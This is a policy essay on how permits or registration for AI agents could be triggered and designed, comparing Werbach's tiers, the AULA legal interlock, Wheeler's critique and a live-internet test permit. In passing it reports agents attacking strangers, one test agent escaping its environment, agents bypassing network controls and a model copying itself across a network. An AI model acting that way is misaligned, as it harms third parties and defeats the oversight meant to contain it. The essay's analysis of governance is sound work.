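Most of the burden of a general permit rule would fall on people whose agents do nothing dangerous. A legislature could avoid much of that burden by requiring permits only for some agents, but it would need a trigger, a measurable fact that determines who has to apply. The trigger could be what an agent does, how many agents an operator runs, how capable the underlying model is, or whether the model's developer has released it.

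### Choosing a trigger

A rule based on actions is the easiest to justify, because it targets the actions that can do harm. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell would require a licence for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets, but not for those that only fill in forms or debug code. Almost every shopping agent would need a licence under this rule. A legislature worried only about large sums could set a threshold of, say, £10,000 a day, which banks could check using their payment records.

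An operator could stay under that limit by giving ten agents £9,900 each. People can try to avoid bank reporting rules in a similar way. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately splitting a payment to avoid the report is a crime. The same approach could work for agents, but only if someone can tell that all ten belong to one operator. A permit for large payments would therefore require identifying the operators of agents below the limit too.

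Agents that contact strangers in bulk could be identified by how many people their operator writes to each day without having dealt with them before. Email providers can count messages, but they can't easily tell who is a stranger, and an operator could spread the messages over several providers.

Running code on other people's machines is even harder to define. Every web page an agent opens makes the site's server run some code, so the law would have to cover only programs that the agent supplies. Even then, it might not cover the agent that submitted malicious code to an open-source project during the British test, because other people would have run that code later, and only if the maintainer had accepted it. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post would have met none of these triggers, since it published only that one post and spent no money.

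The main argument for requiring permits only above a certain scale is that expected harm rises with the number of agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of harming a stranger on any given day, someone who runs one agent can expect an incident about every 27 years, while a firm that runs 10,000 can expect one every day. But a firm could easily lower its agent count by having one agent do ten jobs in a row instead of having ten agents do them at once. Counting users or completed actions would work better, though a firm could still divide those among subsidiaries.

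Permits could depend on capability, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2023 when he asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI. The authority would measure capability with tests, such as hacking exercises, and the results would depend heavily on the test conditions. A model that solves an exercise in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the law required a permit for models that scored above 50%, this model would need one if the test allowed 20 attempts, but not if it allowed only one. A developer could also lower the score by giving the model less time or worse tools. The authority would have to specify all these conditions or do the testing itself.

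Capability is also a property of the model, while much of the danger comes from what the agent can access. A mediocre model with a company's bank password may do more damage than an excellent one without it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes separate registration regimes for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and for autonomous agents.

Establishing whether a model has been released seems simpler. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, so a rule that begins at release may begin too late. Toh (2026) likewise argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that some European duties may already cover such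 uses.

But a developer could sell a "preview" to a few customers and call the model released, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. A permit requirement that ended at release would also reward developers for releasing models early. The requirement would cover even a student's tiny experimental model, so this trigger needs a second condition, such as access to the live internet.

### Werbach's three tiers

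In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach (2026), a legal scholar at the Wharton School, would encourage operators to register by offering them something in return. He adapts the idea from company law, which rewards registration with limited liability, so creditors can normally take a company's assets but not its owners' homes.

| Tier | What it requires | What it gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An entry with a unique identifier | Courts and regulators can recognise the agent |
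| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy | Legal protections for the deployer |
| Full | A surety bond and an agreed way to settle disputes | Money and a procedure are ready if something goes wrong |

A surety bond guarantees money for valid claims. Operators would post it through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when set conditions are met. The terms for disputes would be in a Ricardian contract, a legal document that both people and software can read. This would work better for a claim that a ticket never arrived than for a claim that a blog post was defamatory, because somebody would have to judge whether the post was defamatory.

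If an operator abused the protection, a court could "pierce the veil" and make the operator pay anyway, as courts sometimes do with company owners. The register would also give insurers information about the agents they cover. Werbach expects insurance and registration to reinforce each other, so the system could grow without a government mandate.

Limited liability could leave even less money to pay victims. A rich company that could cap its liability at a $100,000 bond would have less reason to be careful than it has now, because the cap is far below the $2.5 million that made care worthwhile in the earlier insurance example. Werbach's protections begin at the standard tier, before any bond is required, so the size of this problem depends a lot on how generous they are. Registration is also voluntary, so an operator who wants to stay anonymous can ignore it.

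A proposal for Delaware, described by Fortune (2026), would go further by creating a legal form for autonomous systems called an "artificial intelligence company". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) also draws a comparison with the corporation, which has a registered name and assets that a victim can pursue. The Delaware proposal would give Shambaugh a company to sue, but he would gain little if it owned nothing.

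### Tying an agent to a person and a document

In November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) published a more demanding design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It would require an entry for every agent that takes consequential actions and check the agent's authority before each one.

If a travel company ran the Lisbon agent under AULA, it would first enter the agent in a register independent of AI companies. A cryptographic code would tie the entry to the agent's software, so a different program substituted for it would fail the check. The public entry would show no name, but it would be linked to an identified person or organisation accountable for what the agent does.

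The company would then sign documents that set out the agent's authority, both in legal language and as rules that software can apply. The documents might let the agent buy one ticket to Lisbon for up to £200 before Friday. A separate program, the "legal interlock", would compare each proposed act with the documents and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named person. The airline could run its own check. Both sides would record which version of the rules they had applied, so neither would have to trust the other's account.

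A hotel sub-agent would need its own entry and could never have more authority than the agent that started it. If the travel company revoked the first agent's authority, the sub-agent would lose its authority too.

According to Blycha and colleagues, AULA differs from Werbach's scheme mainly in timing. If an agent departs from its registered function, Werbach's scheme relies on liability, the bond and dispute resolution afterwards, while AULA would block the act. They report that banks have begun blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised, or deciding who is liable. AULA addresses the first two problems fairly directly and gives courts better evidence for deciding liability.

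AULA would let the documents set fixed limits, such as a maximum price, and also refer to legislation and court decisions. Software would then judge whether an act complies with the cited law. Lawyers often disagree about such questions, so the interlock would sometimes refuse lawful acts and allow unlawful ones.

AULA makes registration compulsory, but this is not a permit in the strict sense because no official decides whether the agent is safe. Blycha and colleagues compare it with registering a company or a vehicle. They accept that someone could run a copy of a downloadable model outside the system. To show the risk, they cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the test was simplified and made breaking in trivial. AULA wouldn't stop the copying, but participating businesses would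 refuse to sell the copies computing power or buy their services.

That protection grows as more businesses join, so the first ones to adopt AULA would get little from it. They would still have to recognise agents that pose as human customers. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm the design prevents but have not published results. One company, Nooriam, currently controls the specifications of the two protocols the design depends on, though a standards body could take them over.

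### A former regulator's case against licences

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, wrote *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) in reply to Altman's proposal. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler says that these licences shut out competitors and made their holders rich enough to gain political power, which broadcasters then used to weaken the duties meant to serve the public.

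Licences didn't keep everyone else off the air, either. The FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to catch pirate stations. In Wheeler's time, it shut down one that consisted of a laptop connected to a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up because anyone can download a model.

Wheeler calls Altman's idea two-thirds right. He would keep the standards and the dedicated regulator, but apply the standards to everyone instead of a few licensed companies. He thinks the standards should govern a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that emitted a weak radio signal and therefore had to meet the FCC's limits. A comparable standard for agents might prohibit unsolicited bulk email, whatever model wrote it.

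The toy is a slightly awkward example for an opponent of licensing, because Wheeler lists it among products that carry an FCC certification seal. His argument is therefore stronger against licences that limit who may enter a market than against requiring companies to show that their products meet a standard open to everyone.

### Permission to test on the live internet

The closest equivalent of California's test-vehicle permit is Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which governs tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. The provider sends a testing plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider must register the test under a single EU-wide number and be based in the EU or have a legal representative there. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can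 extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority.

Article 60 wouldn't cover tests like those of July 2026, because it applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and attacking computers is not one of them. The permit described below, which nobody has proposed as a whole, therefore combines the European procedure with conditions from California's vehicle permits and with precautions that were missing in July.

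| Part of the permit | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator needs it | The model is unreleased or has its safety filters off, and can reach outside systems | The July tests |
| Holder | The organisation running the test, with the developer as co-signatory if it is a different body | California's permits for manufacturers |
| What it must show | A testing plan, results from a simulated internet, a reason why simulation isn't enough, and a working off switch | EU AI Act and California's stages |
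| Monitoring | A person watching live who can stop the test, and logs that agents can't alter, kept for three years | The July tests and California's crash data |
| Notice | 30 days to the authority, with a copy to the national cybersecurity agency | EU AI Act, except for the copy |
| Insurance | Proof that it can pay for the damage its agents could plausibly do | California |
| Incident reports | Stop at once, and tell victims and the authority within 24 hours | New |
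| Suspension | The authority may suspend, change or end the test immediately | California and the EU |
| Length | Six months, with one extension, and a new application for a new model | EU AI Act, except for the new application |

The permit holder should be the body that controls the network connection, because it can cut the agents off. The authority that issues the permit must be independent of the applicant, so the UK AI Security Institute could not approve its own tests. Article 76 of the EU AI Act lets an authority act on a report from any third party, so a victim like Hugging Face could trigger a suspension. The authority must also give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

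A permit required only for planned internet access would not have covered OpenAI's test, which was supposed to stay offline. Operators of offline hacking tests could instead file a short notice with the cybersecurity agency. If an agent escaped the test environment, they would have to stop the test and report the escape immediately. With these notices, the agency would have had a list of laboratories to call when Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown agent system.

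Incident reports would need two stages. According to The Decoder, the research group METR wants independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, but says narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues report that the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

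The Cato Institute (2026) asks whether a laboratory would still be liable if a government approved its model based on a false safety claim. It should be liable under a test permit, and the statute would need to specify that approval is no defence against a victim's claim. Otherwise, a laboratory might gain more from persuading the authority than from containing its agents.

### Would it slow safety testing?

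Researchers could object that such a permit would burden the people trying to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it. Outside testers may have only a few weeks with a model before release, and a 30-day review could use up all of that time. A developer might then release the model without the test.

Politics can also easily disrupt outside testing. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the Institute before release, but reversed that decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. Requiring a permit would give governments another way to stop a test they disliked.

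The reply is that most safety tests don't need the live internet, and tests that stay offline would need at most a notice. Accidents cause delays too. After its July incident, the Institute took about 65 days to resume most of its testing.

If each test needed its own 30-day review, reviews would save time overall only if they prevented a 65-day pause in nearly half of all tests (30 ÷ 65 = 46%), which is implausible. But if one permit covered ten similar tests, the review would add three days per test, and preventing one such pause in every 21 tests would make up for it. This calculation leaves out harm to strangers, the main reason for having a permit, but it suggests that an authority should approve a laboratory's testing programme and let the laboratory add similar tests by notifying it.

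A programme permit wouldn't help an outside team that has never applied before and gets a new model three weeks ahead of release. The authority could decide such cases within a few days if the team used a testing facility the authority had already inspected.

### A shopper, a firm and a laboratory

None of the published designs discusses all three cases below, so most entries in the table are inferences from their rules.

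| Design | One person's shopping agent | A firm with 10,000 emailing agents | A laboratory testing an unreleased model online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werbach | Basic registration, if she wants it | Standard registration, or full registration with a bond | Full registration would provide a bond, but is voluntary |
| AULA | Registration and a signed £200 limit | An entry for every agent, under shared limits | Registration and a list of permitted targets |
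| Brookings | No licence | No licence, but standards for unwanted email | Compulsory safety testing without a licence |
| Bovell | A licence in the user's name | One company licence, if agents negotiate outside the firm or handle large sums | No clear rule |
| Live-internet test permit | Not needed | Not needed | Needed before the test |

The woman in Leeds would face the most paperwork under AULA and Bovell's scheme, though the provider could handle most of it for her in both. Under either design, no official would test her agent before she bought a ticket. Bovell's licence would work like a payment card. A private licensing company would verify her identity once, and the airline would check that her agent's licence was valid. If somebody hacked the agent, the licensing company could shut it down.

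For the emailing firm, it matters whether a limit applies to each agent or to the whole company. If each agent writes to 40 strangers a day, none exceeds a limit of 50 per agent, although the firm sends 400,000 messages a day. The firm would immediately exceed a limit per company. Bovell, who uses the example of a firm with 100,000 agents, would tie the relevant agents to a single corporate licence. AULA would need 10,000 entries for the emailing firm's agents, but one document could govern them all. The firm might have trouble listing them, since Blycha and colleagues believe that agents are in use without approval inside most organisations. Gmail's rules for bulk senders probably already apply to the firm, so a permit might add little.

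At the laboratory, a bond would help pay victims but wouldn't contain the agents. AULA's interlock could block an agent from attacking a target that was not on the list. However, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls on their network, and an agent that bypassed the interlock could use stolen passwords on systems that don't check for registration. The test permit also relies on technical controls, but it adds a person outside the laboratory who can ask whether those controls work before the agents go online.

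Under these designs, duties increase with the harm an agent could do to other people. Werbach uses tiers, and AULA lets a business demand stronger proof of an agent's identity for riskier dealings. Hadfield and colleagues would also let businesses vary their checks with the risk of the transaction. Wheeler opposes licences but accepts that governments could require developers of the most powerful models to have specialists look for dangerous behaviour. All of them would let the woman in Leeds send her agent shopping without first proving to a regulator that it is safe.
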